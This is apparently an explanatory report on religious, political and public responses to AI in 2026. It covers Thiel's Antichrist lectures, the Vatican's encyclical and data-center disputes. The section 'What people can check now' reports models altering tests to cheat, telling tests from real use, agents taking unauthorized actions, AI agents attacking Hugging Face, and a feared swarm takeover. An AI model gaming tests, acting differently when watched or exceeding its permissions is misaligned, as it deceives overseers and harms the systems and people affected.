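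Thiel reverses the preachers' account. Jimmy Evans expects a world ruler to use AI to watch everybody, whereas Thiel expects the ruler to gain power by promising to protect everybody from AI. Both fear a single government with total surveillance and connect it with Revelation 13. According to Reason, Thiel linked the chapter's ban on buying and selling to tax treaties, financial sanctions and the centralized system for international bank payments. In Evans's account, a law restricting AI could at most take away one of the ruler's tools, but in Thiel's it could help put the ruler in power.

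### Rome and Nashville

Peter Thiel's Rome lectures began on March 15, 2026, a few blocks from the Vatican. Bove (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* that Italian lawmakers attacked Thiel's "scandalous ideas" and demanded more openness about their government's dealings with Palantir. The Catholic universities first associated with the event later denied any official involvement, according to the National Catholic Reporter.

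In July Thiel and his friend Sam Wolfe published *The Pope and the Antichrist*, an essay in First Things that grew out of the lectures. It argues that Pope Benedict XVI privately believed he was living in the end times, and that he saw signs of the Antichrist in Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who hoped a shared global ethic would bring world peace. The essay mentions AI only once, in a list of dangers that young people fear. Thiel's suspicion of AI regulation therefore seems to be part of a wider distrust of anyone who promises to make the whole world safe.

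Thiel returned to AI in Nashville. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that he accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV of using the technology's unpopularity to make themselves popular. He also said that effective altruism had "brainwashed" a significant portion of the people working on AI. By then Altman and Musk had both backed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, so Thiel was at odds with the heads of three leading AI companies. The local reporter Eli Motycka attended about six hours of lectures and summed them up in the headline *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*.

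### Replies from theologians

Thiel describes a choice between Antichrist and Armageddon, and he hopes that Christians can avoid both. The theologian Douglas Farrow answers that there is no such choice in the Bible. In *Corrupting the Katechon* (2026), he writes that Armageddon is "Antichrist's doing and Antichrist's fate", so anyone who expects one should expect the other. He also asks why Thiel and Wolfe show so little interest in Jesus, whose return is the point of the story for most Christians.

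The word "katechon" in Farrow's title is Greek for "restrainer". In 2 Thessalonians 2, an unnamed restrainer holds back the "lawless one", whom tradition often identifies with the Antichrist. Thiel uses the word for a political power that can resist a world state. Decades ago, the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver introduced him to the work of Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who made the idea popular in the Nazi period. In *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!*, Palaver (2025) credits Thiel with seeing that a restrainer can easily turn into the Antichrist, but thinks Thiel still expects too much from political power. Palaver wants the church to resist evil by renouncing violence, and warns that Russian church leaders have used the idea of the restrainer to bless the war in Ukraine.

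Thiel's use of 1 Thessalonians 5:3 is also doubtful. *EA as Antichrist* notes that the verse is usually taken to describe people who feel secure just before disaster surprises them, and that it doesn't say the Antichrist promises them safety. One study Bible compares the verse with Jeremiah's complaint about false prophets who said that all was well. On that reading, AI safety researchers are more like Jeremiah, and the people who tell them to stop worrying are more like the false prophets.

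Other critics turn the accusation on Thiel. Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, notes that Thiel has extreme wealth, political influence and technology that helps the state watch its citizens. This is a fair criticism of Palantir, given that Thiel fears a surveillance state. But this reasoning is no better at identifying the Antichrist than the method that led people to name Napoleon and Franklin Roosevelt.

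### Replies from AI safety researchers

The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘* quotes Yudkowsky's dry reply, given to The Washington Post, that as he understood it, authorities from several denominations did not consider Thiel's view compatible with conventional Christian belief. He may well be right, but the political half of Thiel's argument doesn't depend on the Bible. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers that they were slow to give back.

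Many safety researchers share that fear, and some worry that AI surveillance could make such powers permanent. Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which Thiel cites as a blueprint for world government, says that global policing could protect civilization from dangerous inventions but could also help despots put down rebellions. The researchers disagree with Thiel on two questions of fact.

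They disagree first about how powerful AI will become. Thiel has compared it to the internet in the late 1990s and doubted that it would even end the stagnation. If he is right, strict controls would sacrifice a great deal and prevent little. Someone who expects AI systems to be far more capable than people within a few years will accept much greater sacrifices.

They also disagree about whether restraint requires a world state. A 1946 film excerpted in the Hoover interview offered its audience a choice of "one world or none". Eighty years later the world has neither destroyed itself nor united under one government. Countries have limited nuclear weapons through treaties and inspections, with mixed success. Thiel replies that regulation can spread worldwide without a treaty, because regulators elsewhere defer to the U.S. Food and Drug Administration. But those countries keep their own governments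 and can stop deferring. Amodei's plan for outside evaluators and agreed standards is closer to these arrangements than to a world state. A permanent ban on superintelligence would fit Thiel's argument better, because someone would have to check every large computing cluster in the world.

Thiel also justifies putting the Antichrist first by saying that nobody else is worried about him. Neglect can justify giving a danger more attention, but it is not evidence that the danger is likely. Safety researchers used the same argument when few people took AI risk seriously, but they also needed evidence of a mechanism.

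### Scholars of religion on AI

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses with popular books by technologists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. The ancient writers felt out of place in a corrupt world and looked forward to a new one, where the faithful would receive purified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil found biological life limited and expected people to escape death by copying their minds into machines. Geraci argued that the technologists had inherited a religious way of imagining the future, though he did not claim that they secretly believed in God. He also argued that such promises helped to win prestige and funding for their field.

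His thesis fits the optimists best. Moravec and Kurzweil promised a kind of heaven, and neither wrote about the tests and incident reports that fill the *International AI Safety Report*. Some later writing about extinction may have the same religious origins, but a historian would have to show this for each text.

Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, studies how people apply religious ideas to AI, not whether those ideas are true. She examined tweets whose writers said they had been "blessed by the algorithm", for example when a website showed their work to more people. She has also written about Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment posted in 2010 on LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded. In it, a future AI punishes everyone who knew it might exist and did not help create it. Singler compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe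 in God because the possible reward is infinite. Most people on the forum did not accept the basilisk, but a few reported distress.

Singler and the computer scientist Murray Shanahan published conversations with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, about consciousness and the end of the world. In *AIs awaken 'demigods' (or so they say . . .)*, the journalist Andrew Brown (2025) reports that when Shanahan told the model to play an "incarnate Goddess", it produced heavily capitalised text about a "Supernova of Psychosexual Sorcery". Brown traces this style to science fiction and New Age writing, which also shaped many users' imaginations, so the output makes some sense to them. A moderator of a Reddit forum for AI enthusiasts told reporters that he had banned more than 100 people whose chatbots had convinced them they had made a god or become one.

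Beliefs about AI can change events whether or not they are true. Jedlička gives an example from sociology in which a sound bank fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. He suggests that the expectation of superintelligence could disrupt society in a similar way before it exists. Investors may spend fortunes on it, workers may give up on careers, and governments may treat it as a weapon, but none of this would be evidence that superintelligence is near.

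### Is AI risk a religion?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the charge most bluntly in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that worry about AI risk had become a cult with all the marks of a millenarian movement, meaning one that expects a sudden and total transformation of society. The likenesses are easy to find:

- A coming event, Christ's return or the arrival of superintelligence, divides history in two.
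- Afterward there is either salvation, with no disease or poverty, or destruction.
- A small group understands what is coming while most people carry on as usual.
- Members of the group rearrange their lives around it, and some give up good jobs.
- Predicted dates pass. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to do any work a man can do within twenty years.

The conclusion to draw from the list depends on what "religion" means. If it means any set of beliefs about ultimate matters that gives people a community and a purpose, some AI safety circles qualify, as do some political parties, and their beliefs could still be correct. If it means belief that ignores evidence, the likenesses alone cannot show that these circles are religious. Showing that would require examining the evidence and how their members respond to it.

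The year 2000 computer problem is a useful comparison because people gave it both religious and technical interpretations. Many programs stored years as two digits, and engineers warned that these programs would read "00" as 1900. Some Christian writers took the same fault as a sign of the end times, as in *Y2K=666?*. Both groups predicted a catastrophe on a particular date and drew on special knowledge. Engineers could test their prediction by setting a computer's clock forward to January 1, 2000 and watching what the software did, but the religious claim could not be tested in a similar way. Many programs failed the engineers' tests, and companies repaired them.

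The likeness justifies some caution about testimony. People who enjoy belonging to a group with special knowledge, or who have built careers on a danger, may accept weak arguments for it. Their personal probabilities, such as Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, therefore deserve less weight, but this is a much weaker reason to doubt an experiment that a skeptic can repeat. The same caution applies to Andreessen, who invests in AI companies and promises salvation in the title of his essay.

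### What people can check now

Andreessen also asked the better question of what the testable hypothesis is and what would falsify it. That question now has an answer for some of the expert claims.

| Claim | How someone could check it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a measurable stand-in for a goal can teach a model to cheat | Train models and look for altered tests | Researchers have observed it many times |
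| Some models can tell a test from real use | Compare their behavior and written reasoning in both | Supported by laboratory evidence |
| AI agents sometimes take actions nobody authorized | Search records of what they did | Confirmed, but the rate is unknown |
| A misaligned swarm could soon take over the internet | Let agents attack an isolated copy of a network | Open; Amodei's 6 to 12 months end in September 2027 |
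| A system far more capable than people would escape their control | Study weaker systems and extrapolate | Nobody can test it directly |
| The chance of extinction is 10%, or 99% | None, since it would happen only once | A personal judgment |

The first three claims could have turned out false. If models had never altered a test or exceeded their permissions, the case for misalignment would be much weaker. It would also weaken if such behavior became rarer as models grew more capable. Amodei's forecast is harder to test, because a year without incident might mean that he was wrong or that companies took his advice.

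Nobody can test the claim about much more capable systems before someone builds one, and by then a test could be dangerous. Critics are right to press this weakness, though it is common in safety work. Engineers cannot observe a meltdown at every reactor in advance, so they test pumps and valves and calculate what would happen if several failed together. Such calculations are far less reliable for AI, because nobody has a well-tested theory of how a system's behavior changes as it becomes more capable.

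Thiel's prophecy is harder for critics to test. He told the Hoover Institution that the Antichrist could be a type, a system or a person. In San Francisco he predicted a youthful conqueror of about 33, the age at which Jesus and Alexander the Great died, but then said that "maybe in our gerontocracy, 66 is the new 33". His political claim, that fear of AI makes people willing to accept a world government, is easier to test. A pollster could show a warning about AI to half of a sample, then ask everyone how much power they would give a world government.

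## Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI and other religious institutions

Pope Leo XIV first raised the subject of AI on his third day as pope, in May 2025, according to The Express Tribune's *Pope Leo calls for AI systems that don't foster divisions* (2026). A year later he made it the subject of his first encyclical, a formal letter in which a pope sets out Catholic teaching. Peter Thiel accused Leo of using fear of AI to make himself popular, but Leo had taken up the subject more than a year before the warnings of September 2026. The Vatican treats AI as something that people make and must govern, and several other large religious institutions take a similar position.

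### The encyclical and the note before it

*Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity") is Leo XIV's (2026) encyclical on "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". It begins with the "res novae", or new things, of our time. The phrase recalls *Rerum Novarum*, the 1891 encyclical in which Leo XIII responded to the Industrial Revolution by defending fair wages and workers' associations. Leo XIV signed his encyclical on May 15, 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*. The first chapter traces Catholic social doctrine, the church's teaching on economic and political life, from Leo XIII to recent popes.

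According to Wikipedia, Pope Leo XIV presented his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* himself on May 25, and the guests included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Most popes have left the presentation of an encyclical to cardinals.

Leo built on the Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on the relationship between artificial and human intelligence. Two departments of the church's central administration wrote it, and Pope Francis approved it three months before he died. An encyclical carries more authority because the pope issues it in his own name, but the note goes through the uses of AI one by one. News coverage focused on its call for regulation, although Commonweal describes much of it as a reflection on what AI means for our understanding of human beings.

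### What a machine lacks

Some researchers define intelligence by what a system can do, so a machine that did everything a person can do would be just as intelligent. The Vatican rejects this definition because it reduces the mind to its functions. In Catholic teaching, a person is an inseparable unity of body and soul who lives in relationship with other people and with God. The Vatican holds that even a future AI that appeared truly intelligent would "still remain functional in nature".

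The Vatican would not accept any test score as proof that a machine has human dignity. A machine without any inner life could still be unsafe, since it could do great damage to a computer network.

The Vatican also holds that only a human being can be morally responsible. It quotes the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it unworthy of people to transfer their responsibility to a machine. On this view, a person must be held accountable if an AI system kills a civilian or wrongly refuses a patient treatment.

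### Work, truth, war and power

The Vatican argues that AI often makes workers adapt to the speed of machines instead of supporting them, and that it can take away their skills, monitor them automatically and leave them with repetitive tasks. If companies use it to replace people, a few may gain while many become poorer, and human labor could lose its economic value. The News International's *Pope Leo warns of AI apocalypse, urges strict global ethics oversight* (2026) reports that Leo compares this with the Industrial Revolution and warns of mass displacement that would leave people in "forced inactivity".

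The Vatican distinguishes false information that AI produces by accident from deepfakes, which people make to deceive. Both can lead the public to doubt everything, until each group has its own version of the facts. The Vatican also worries that students will get answers from AI without learning to reason and will come to depend on it. It sees a deeper dependence in people who look to AI for meaning, which it believes only God can give.

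The encyclical's strictest language is about war. Leo writes that remote-controlled weapons have already made killing feel more distant, and that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage and could start an arms race. He repeats Pope Francis's call for a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons, which can identify and strike targets without direct human intervention.

Leo has gone further, saying that AI as a whole "needs to be disarmed". The Catholic Weekly's *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026) reports that he came to this view because he had heard "very troubling voices" in the industry warn of weapons beyond effective human governance. According to The News International, disarming AI includes breaking monopolistic control of the technology and keeping algorithms under international oversight. He had asked world leaders in May for global rules for the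 industry.

Leo returned to the subject of power in August, when he addressed Catholic legislators meeting on the theme of "Human Dignity and Artificial Intelligence". In *Address to Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network*, Leo XIV (2026) called this theme one of the defining questions of our age. Gioino (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*, reports his warning that AI could become a tool of "economic colonialism". The Pope addresses the concentration of power, which the main official account, the *International AI Safety Report*, left out of its 2026 edition.

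### Surveillance and loss of control

The Vatican bases its case for privacy on human freedom and dignity. AI can infer how a person behaves and thinks from a small amount of data, and whoever holds the data gains power over that person. A government could use the same methods to control how believers practice their religion. The Vatican accepts that AI has proper uses, but calls surveillance unjustifiable when it aims to exploit people, restrict their freedom or benefit a few while harming many. It wants regulators to watch for overreach and hold those responsible publicly accountable.

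The Vatican's position is close to the ACLU's on license plate cameras, but it has a different basis. Jimmy Evans also fears that a ruler will monitor believers, but the Vatican proposes regulation and doesn't treat today's cameras as preparation for the Antichrist.

The Vatican says that existential risk "demands serious attention", reasoning that it is a small step from machines that kill precisely on their own to machines capable of destruction on a large scale. Most experts who fear a loss of control start with errors in training, which can occur without any weapon. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore do little about a coding agent that breaks into other companies' servers.

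The Vatican then adds that malicious people are the "more immediate and pressing concern", because AI is a tool that extends human power, and people have abused power throughout history. Most respondents to Quinnipiac's September poll also put misuse first. But the Vatican's ranking dates from January 2025, long before AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Calling AI a tool also takes a side in the experts' dispute over whether AI systems are tools or agents. The Vatican may be right that AI should remain a tool, but whether it will depends on how the systems behave.

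The two accounts can be compared category by category:

| Expert category | The Vatican's concern | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Deepfakes, oppressive surveillance, AI in the hands of malicious people | The Vatican considers this more pressing than existential risk |
| Malfunctions | False answers, and bias in medical tools | Little difference about the facts |
| Loss of control | Weapons that escape human oversight | Experts usually begin with errors in training |
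| Systemic risks | Lost jobs and skills, distrust, dependence | The Vatican values work apart from the income it brings |
| None | People putting AI in the place of God | A religious claim, outside the experts' subject |

The Vatican comes closest to the preachers in the last row. It calls substituting a human product for God idolatry, and observes that AI may be more seductive than the idols of the Old Testament because it can speak, or seems to. It cites Revelation 13:15, the verse about the speaking image, as a comparison, without claiming that the prophecy has come true. In its view, people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity, since human beings built the system and wrote the material it learned from.

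### Moral claims that no experiment could settle

Suppose that in trials, autonomous drones killed one civilian by mistake in every 100 strikes, while human pilots killed two. A general who counted only those deaths would choose the drones. The Vatican would still object, however accurate the drones became, because it holds that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

A critic can fairly reply that the civilian whom the drones would have spared also has a claim, and that a rule that leads to more deaths needs a very strong justification. The Vatican also argues that such weapons make war more likely. If so, total deaths could rise even if each strike became more accurate. Historians and political scientists could look for evidence of that, but they could not determine from it whether leaving the decision to a machine is wrong in itself.

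Work raises a similar problem. If AI did most jobs and a tax on its owners gave everyone a comfortable income, the Vatican would still see a harm that an economist measuring lost earnings would not, because it regards work as a way for people to grow and to serve one another. Researchers could ask people without jobs whether they were happy, but the answers would not show whether a contented life without work lacks something a human life ought to have.

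"Social scoring" is the practice of judging people by data about their past behavior. The Vatican says that past behavior should not deny anyone the opportunity to change. If an algorithm correctly predicts that 90% of a certain group will fail to repay a loan, a bank that refuses the whole group also refuses the 10% who would have repaid. A more accurate algorithm would reduce the number of people wrongly refused, but accuracy alone cannot determine how sure a bank must be before it refuses someone.

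### The appeals of September 2026

The Vatican was discussing an AI slowdown before the heads of the AI companies began calling for one. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*, wrote that Leo had been talking about a pause long before the "recent pandemonium". Paolo Benanti, a priest who advises the Vatican on AI, told Reuters that this was "not happening on day zero for the Holy See".

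Leo spoke about AI several times that month. He called for systems that do not foster divisions. The Catholic Herald's *Pope urges AI to serve the common good amid growing concerns* reports that he asked a conference in Rome to make innovation serve human dignity. On September 24 he told the Pontifical Academy of Sciences that AI could benefit humanity but had introduced "new dangers to security and international peace", according to The News International. He urged leaders to "govern wisely".

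Leo sounded calmer than some researchers. On the flight home from France on September 28, he told journalists that he could still "sleep at night" but cautioned them against dismissing the warnings (The Dialog, *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real*, 2026). He added that "we can't just sit back" (Dulle, *Pope Leo is not 'in panic mode' about an A.I. catastrophe*, 2026). He gave no probability of disaster. A pope has no special knowledge of how likely one is, and his appeals for shared rules do not depend on a particular estimate.

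### Baptists, evangelicals, Muslims and Jews

The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution on AI in June 2023. The delegates asked that any rules for AI make human dignity central, and urged Christians to help shape the technology instead of only reacting to it. They also told people who use AI to do so honestly and never to deceive or exploit others. The resolution records the view of one annual meeting and does not bind local churches.

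The denomination's public policy arm had already published a longer evangelical statement of principles in 2019. Its signers accepted that AI would far surpass many human abilities, but denied that it could ever have the same worth as a human being. They were more permissive than the Vatican about using AI in war. They thought it might save lives and protect civilians, provided that people oversaw any lethal action and remained morally responsible for it.

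In May 2025, two evangelical leaders addressed the loss of control more directly in an open letter to President Trump. Johnnie Moore, an informal adviser to Trump during his first term, and Samuel Rodriguez, who leads a large network of Hispanic evangelical churches, supported the rapid development of AI that could cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposed building autonomous machines smarter than people that nobody knew how to control. An AI safety researcher could draw the same distinction, which does not depend on any view of the end times.

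Muslim and Jewish leaders have joined the Vatican in a shorter statement, the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The Pontifical Academy for Life launched it in 2020, with Microsoft and IBM among the first signers. In January 2023, the Islamic scholar Abdallah bin Bayyah signed for the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, and Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel's council also signed. Representatives of several Asian religions signed at a meeting in Hiroshima in 2024. The signers endorse six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy.

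People who disagree about God can agree on such a list because it omits their reasons, along with most of the hard cases. By contrast, the law committee of Conservative Judaism's rabbis approved a long legal opinion on AI in 2019 that addressed questions such as who is liable when an autonomous machine causes harm and whether a machine could perform a religious duty on someone's behalf.

### What churchgoers think

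Churchgoers may not share the views in official religious statements. In September 2025 Lifeway Research, an evangelical polling organization, found that 61% of American Protestant churchgoers were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity.

Churchgoers could take "influence on Christianity" to mean, for example, pastors generating sermons with chatbots, false teaching, or the speaking image of Revelation, so the 61% figure does not show support for any of the claims about demons or the Antichrist. The figure also excludes Catholics and people who rarely attend church, and it predates both the encyclical and the warnings of 2026.

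Findings that the Christian research firm Barna published in 2026 are harder to interpret because they include both a fear that AI will replace God and trust in the spiritual advice that AI gives. Different people may hold these views, but one person could easily hold both. Someone who finds a chatbot's explanation of a difficult psalm useful may still worry about a neighbor who confides in it every night. People also tend to expect AI's harms to fall on others, as in the polls about jobs.

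The greater practical concern for churches is that people will trust a chatbot's advice. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, while a pastor sometimes has to tell people they are wrong. The Vatican's warning about an idol that can speak applies better to dependence on chatbots than to a machine that demands worship, because a person can gradually come to depend on a chatbot without deciding to revere it.

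### Too vague or too restrictive

"Human dignity" gives little help with many practical decisions. For example, the Vatican's rule against surveillance that restricts people's freedom does not specify whether a town should keep license plate records for seven days or thirty. The police chief and the ACLU could both claim to follow the rule even if they disagreed on the number of days.

Defenders can answer that picking the number is not a church's job. The Vatican appeals to subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the appropriate level, from families and companies to governments and international organizations. *Rerum Novarum* set no hourly wage either, yet Catholic unions and political parties drew on it for decades. Giraud's *Beyond Anti-Modernism and Techno-Optimism* examines how much Leo's letter borrows from such older papal traditions. Some of the Vatican's rules are also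 quite specific, including those on autonomous weapons and medical treatment. The defense works less well for an appeal to "govern wisely", since governments already believe they do.

Other critics think that religious caution will hold back useful technology. In a 2023 manifesto, Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowdown of AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder". One test of this objection is the Vatican's rule that decisions about medical treatment must always remain with a human being. Some clinics have no doctor, and waiting for one can be dangerous.

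A nurse in such a clinic could follow the rule by making the decision with an AI's advice, and the Vatican hopes that AI will extend care to isolated people. The rule therefore leads to avoidable deaths only where an AI acting alone does better than a person it advises. That may become more common as AI improves, and the church would then have to defend the rule despite those deaths. But doctors have been found to get worse at detecting tumors without AI after relying on it for a few months, so a rule that keeps people making decisions may preserve skills they will need when the system fails.

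Massaro (2026), in *A.I. and the human person*, calls Leo's judgments about the promises and risks of AI "measured". That seems fair, since the Pope has not condemned AI as such. But a measured rule can still be wrong, so each of Leo's rules needs its own defense.

### AI safety advocates and the churches

Campaigners against uncontrolled AI have sought religious allies, who can reach people who don't read research papers. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Benanti, a Catholic priest, and Moore, an evangelical, both signed it, as did computer scientists such as Yoshua Bengio. The signatories could support the same policy without sharing religious beliefs.

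Olah's visit to the Vatican was a different kind of cooperation, because he came from Anthropic, a company that sells AI. Leo XIV (2026) thanked him at the presentation and accepted his invitation "to walk together, to listen and to speak" (*Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*). Leo called it a sign of hope that people with such differences could listen to one another. Cooperation gives the church access to people who know how the systems work. It also gives Anthropic a respected partner, which could make outsiders less inclined to question the company's conduct. Leo's remarks on the same day about disarming AI suggest that the company did not silence him, but the church will need advisers from outside the industry if it wants to judge what companies tell it.

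Advocates also have to consider what a congregation already believes. Matthew Billet's survey suggests that a warning about extinction may have little effect in a church that expects God to decide when history ends. The same church might respond to an argument about honesty, caring for children or looking after creation, which its members already accept as their responsibilities.

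## Data centers and conspiracy claims in the United States in 2026

Many Americans first have to take a position on AI when a company wants to build a data center near their home. Local disputes over these buildings grew in 2026, and people on several sides said a hidden plan was behind events. Some opponents said the centers exist to spy on everyone. President Trump said there was a conspiracy against the centers. Critics of the AI companies accused them of inventing stories of doom for their own benefit.

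### What an AI data center does

A data center is a building full of computers that store and process data. Chips in these buildings usually calculate a chatbot's replies, and developers train new models there on many chips working together. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), training relies mainly on graphics processing units, chips that can each draw up to 700 watts and may run near that limit for long periods.

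The chips turn this electricity into heat, so the building needs constant cooling. A "hyperscale" center, the largest kind, has at least 5,000 servers and can draw more than 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 homes. American data centers used about 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, and by some projections their share could reach 12% by 2028. According to one estimate from 2024, AI accounted for only 10% to 20% of data centers' energy use, and the rest went to ordinary computing, such as websites, video and business records.

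### Power, water, land and noise

Data centers can raise electricity bills far from where they stand. PJM Interconnection runs the power grid in all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois. It holds auctions to pay power plants to be available in a future year, and it forecasts peak demand to decide how much to buy. When the forecast grows faster than the supply, the price rises for all customers.

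PJM's independent market monitor estimates that existing and forecast data centers made up 9% of the wholesale price of power in the first seven months of 2026, or $10.48 per megawatt-hour (Utility Dive, 2026). A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9 a month of this if its supplier passed on the full cost. In PJM's December 2025 auction, data centers accounted for $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion cost, and about $6.2 billion of that was for centers that did not exist yet, according to Utility Dive.

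Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers. The state legislature's auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, studied them in 2024 and found that they were paying the full cost of their own electric service, but that their growing demand would probably raise other customers' costs. If nothing limited that demand, it could add nearly $40 to a household's monthly electricity bill by 2040, according to WHRO.

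Water use is a smaller problem nationally but can be serious locally. Many centers cool their equipment by evaporating water, which saves electricity. A 100-megawatt center uses about as much water as 2,600 households, but enough electricity for 80,000. In one Oregon city, Google's data centers accounted for nearly 30% of water use, after tripling their consumption in five years. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026) adds that agreements between cities and operators may limit what the public can learn about how much water the centers use and at what price. JLARC considered water use in Virginia sustainable for now.

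Neighbors also complain of a constant hum, which JLARC's staff compared to air conditioning. JLARC found that 55% of the 20 data centers in Fairfax County, Virginia, are within 200 feet of a residential zone, according to the local news site FFXnow. In neighboring Loudoun County, which has 71 centers, the figure is 24%. Some newer projects take up far more land. The Stratos Project in Box Elder County, Utah, would cover 40,000 acres, or more than 60 square miles.

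These effects vary so much from place to place that boosters and opponents can both find striking figures. A policy brief from George Mason University (2026) describes many of their claims as "technically sourced but selectively framed". For example, an opponent could cite the Oregon city as if it were typical, and a developer could tell that city's residents that data centers use only a small share of the nation's water.

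### The rise in opposition

In both of its 2026 surveys, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked, "would you (oppose) or (support) the construction of new data centers in your area?" Opposition rose from 49% in February–March to 61% in June–July, while support fell from 21% to 14%. The table shows the percentage opposed in each group.

| Group | Feb.–March | June–July |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 49% | 61% |
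| Democrats | 57% | 69% |
| Independents | 51% | 53% |
| Republicans | 39% | 54% |
| Ages 18–29 | 58% | 70% |
| Ages 30–49 | 52% | 60% |
| Ages 50–64 | 45% | 58% |
| Ages 65 and over | 41% | 57% |

Among the 1,241 people who answered both polls, opposition to data centers rose by 12.5 points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The rise therefore reflects many people changing their answers, not a difference in who was polled. Most of the increase was in strong opposition, which went from 31% to 44%. These respondents' view of AI in general hardly changed, so they seem to have turned against data centers rather than against AI.

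Some of the opposition is specifically to having a data center nearby. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) describes an August YouGov survey in which 33% of Republicans said new data centers were bad for the country. A larger share of Republicans, 54%, told Annenberg they opposed one in their area. The gap was smaller among Democrats (60% and 69%).

### Are data centers built to watch everyone?

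Tom DeWeese, a property-rights campaigner, wrote about data centers in August for The New American, the magazine of the right-wing John Birch Society. The summary of *Are AI and its Massive Data Centers the Answer* (DeWeese, 2026) calls them "data (surveillance) centers" and describes their purpose as "the gathering of data on every single American and more". DeWeese and Meder (2026) present a longer version of the argument in *Are AI and its massive data centers the answer*. They argue that government and technology companies first set up devices to capture data and then needed something clever enough to use it, and they write that "AI was designed to constantly watch you, learn from you". They expect AI eventually to punish people automatically, without a judge or jury.

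They can point to real programs. *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* (Schneier and Cohn, 2026) describes how the U.S. government moved from wiretapping particular suspects to mass collection after the September 11, 2001, attacks, and how ordinary law enforcement now routinely uses mass surveillance. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. The agency has its own large data center in Utah. DeWeese and Meder also cite Palantir's Gotham software, which lets police search many kinds of records together, and a remark by Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, that constant AI surveillance would keep citizens on their best behavior.

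None of this explains why companies are building so many data centers now, because storing records about everyone takes little space. Suppose a government kept one gigabyte on each of 340 million Americans, enough for hundreds of thousands of pages of text per person. That would fill about 11,300 hard drives of 30 terabytes each. At 10 watts per drive, they would draw about 0.11 megawatts, roughly a thousandth of the power of one hyperscale center. Backup copies and other equipment might multiply that by ten, to about 1%.

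DeWeese and Meder could answer that the power is for analyzing the records, not storing them. Using AI to analyze every camera feed and message would take enormous computing capacity. But the companies have a simpler reason to build data centers, which is that customers pay for chatbots and coding agents that run on the same chips. Contracts or internal records showing that government surveillance used most of the new capacity would be good evidence for the claim. DeWeese and Meder trace Google's origins partly to research grants from intelligence agencies, but that is weak evidence of who uses a data center thirty years later.

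Some people who make conspiracy claims about data centers write that Microsoft's Copilot takes screenshots from people's computers, phones and televisions every few seconds. This description resembles Recall, a feature of some Windows computers that saves frequent pictures of the screen. After security researchers criticized Recall in 2024, Microsoft made it optional, and the company says the pictures stay on the user's computer. People may reasonably distrust such a feature, but it doesn't need a data center, so the example counts against the claims about data centers.

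It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that data centers, like license plate cameras, could be built for one purpose and later used for another, making surveillance cheaper. Limits on government access to data would address that danger wherever the computers were, while blocking one data center would only move the work elsewhere.

### Is there a conspiracy that helps China?

Trump made the accusation on September 14, two days after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development. Reuters' *Trump says there is a ‘sick conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026) quotes his post about "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", which he said made only China happy. He did not name any conspirators or say that China was directing them, although others have made that claim about China.

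In Utah, hundreds of people protested against the Stratos Project. Its lead investor, the television personality Kevin O'Leary, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that the organizers were proxies for the Chinese government. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) reports that O'Leary later said he had no evidence and now faces a defamation lawsuit.

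However, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that produced posts against American data centers as part of a covert campaign. According to OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), the operators were probably employees of a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans and asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips about rising power prices, then posted the results on X with links to genuine news stories. One of their hashtags was #capacityauction, a reference to PJM's auctions.

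In August, X announced that 200 accounts in a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 could manipulate the debate about AI and energy. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, looked for their posts in an archive of suspended accounts. His hashtag search found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Linvill said that no real people saw these posts about data centers.

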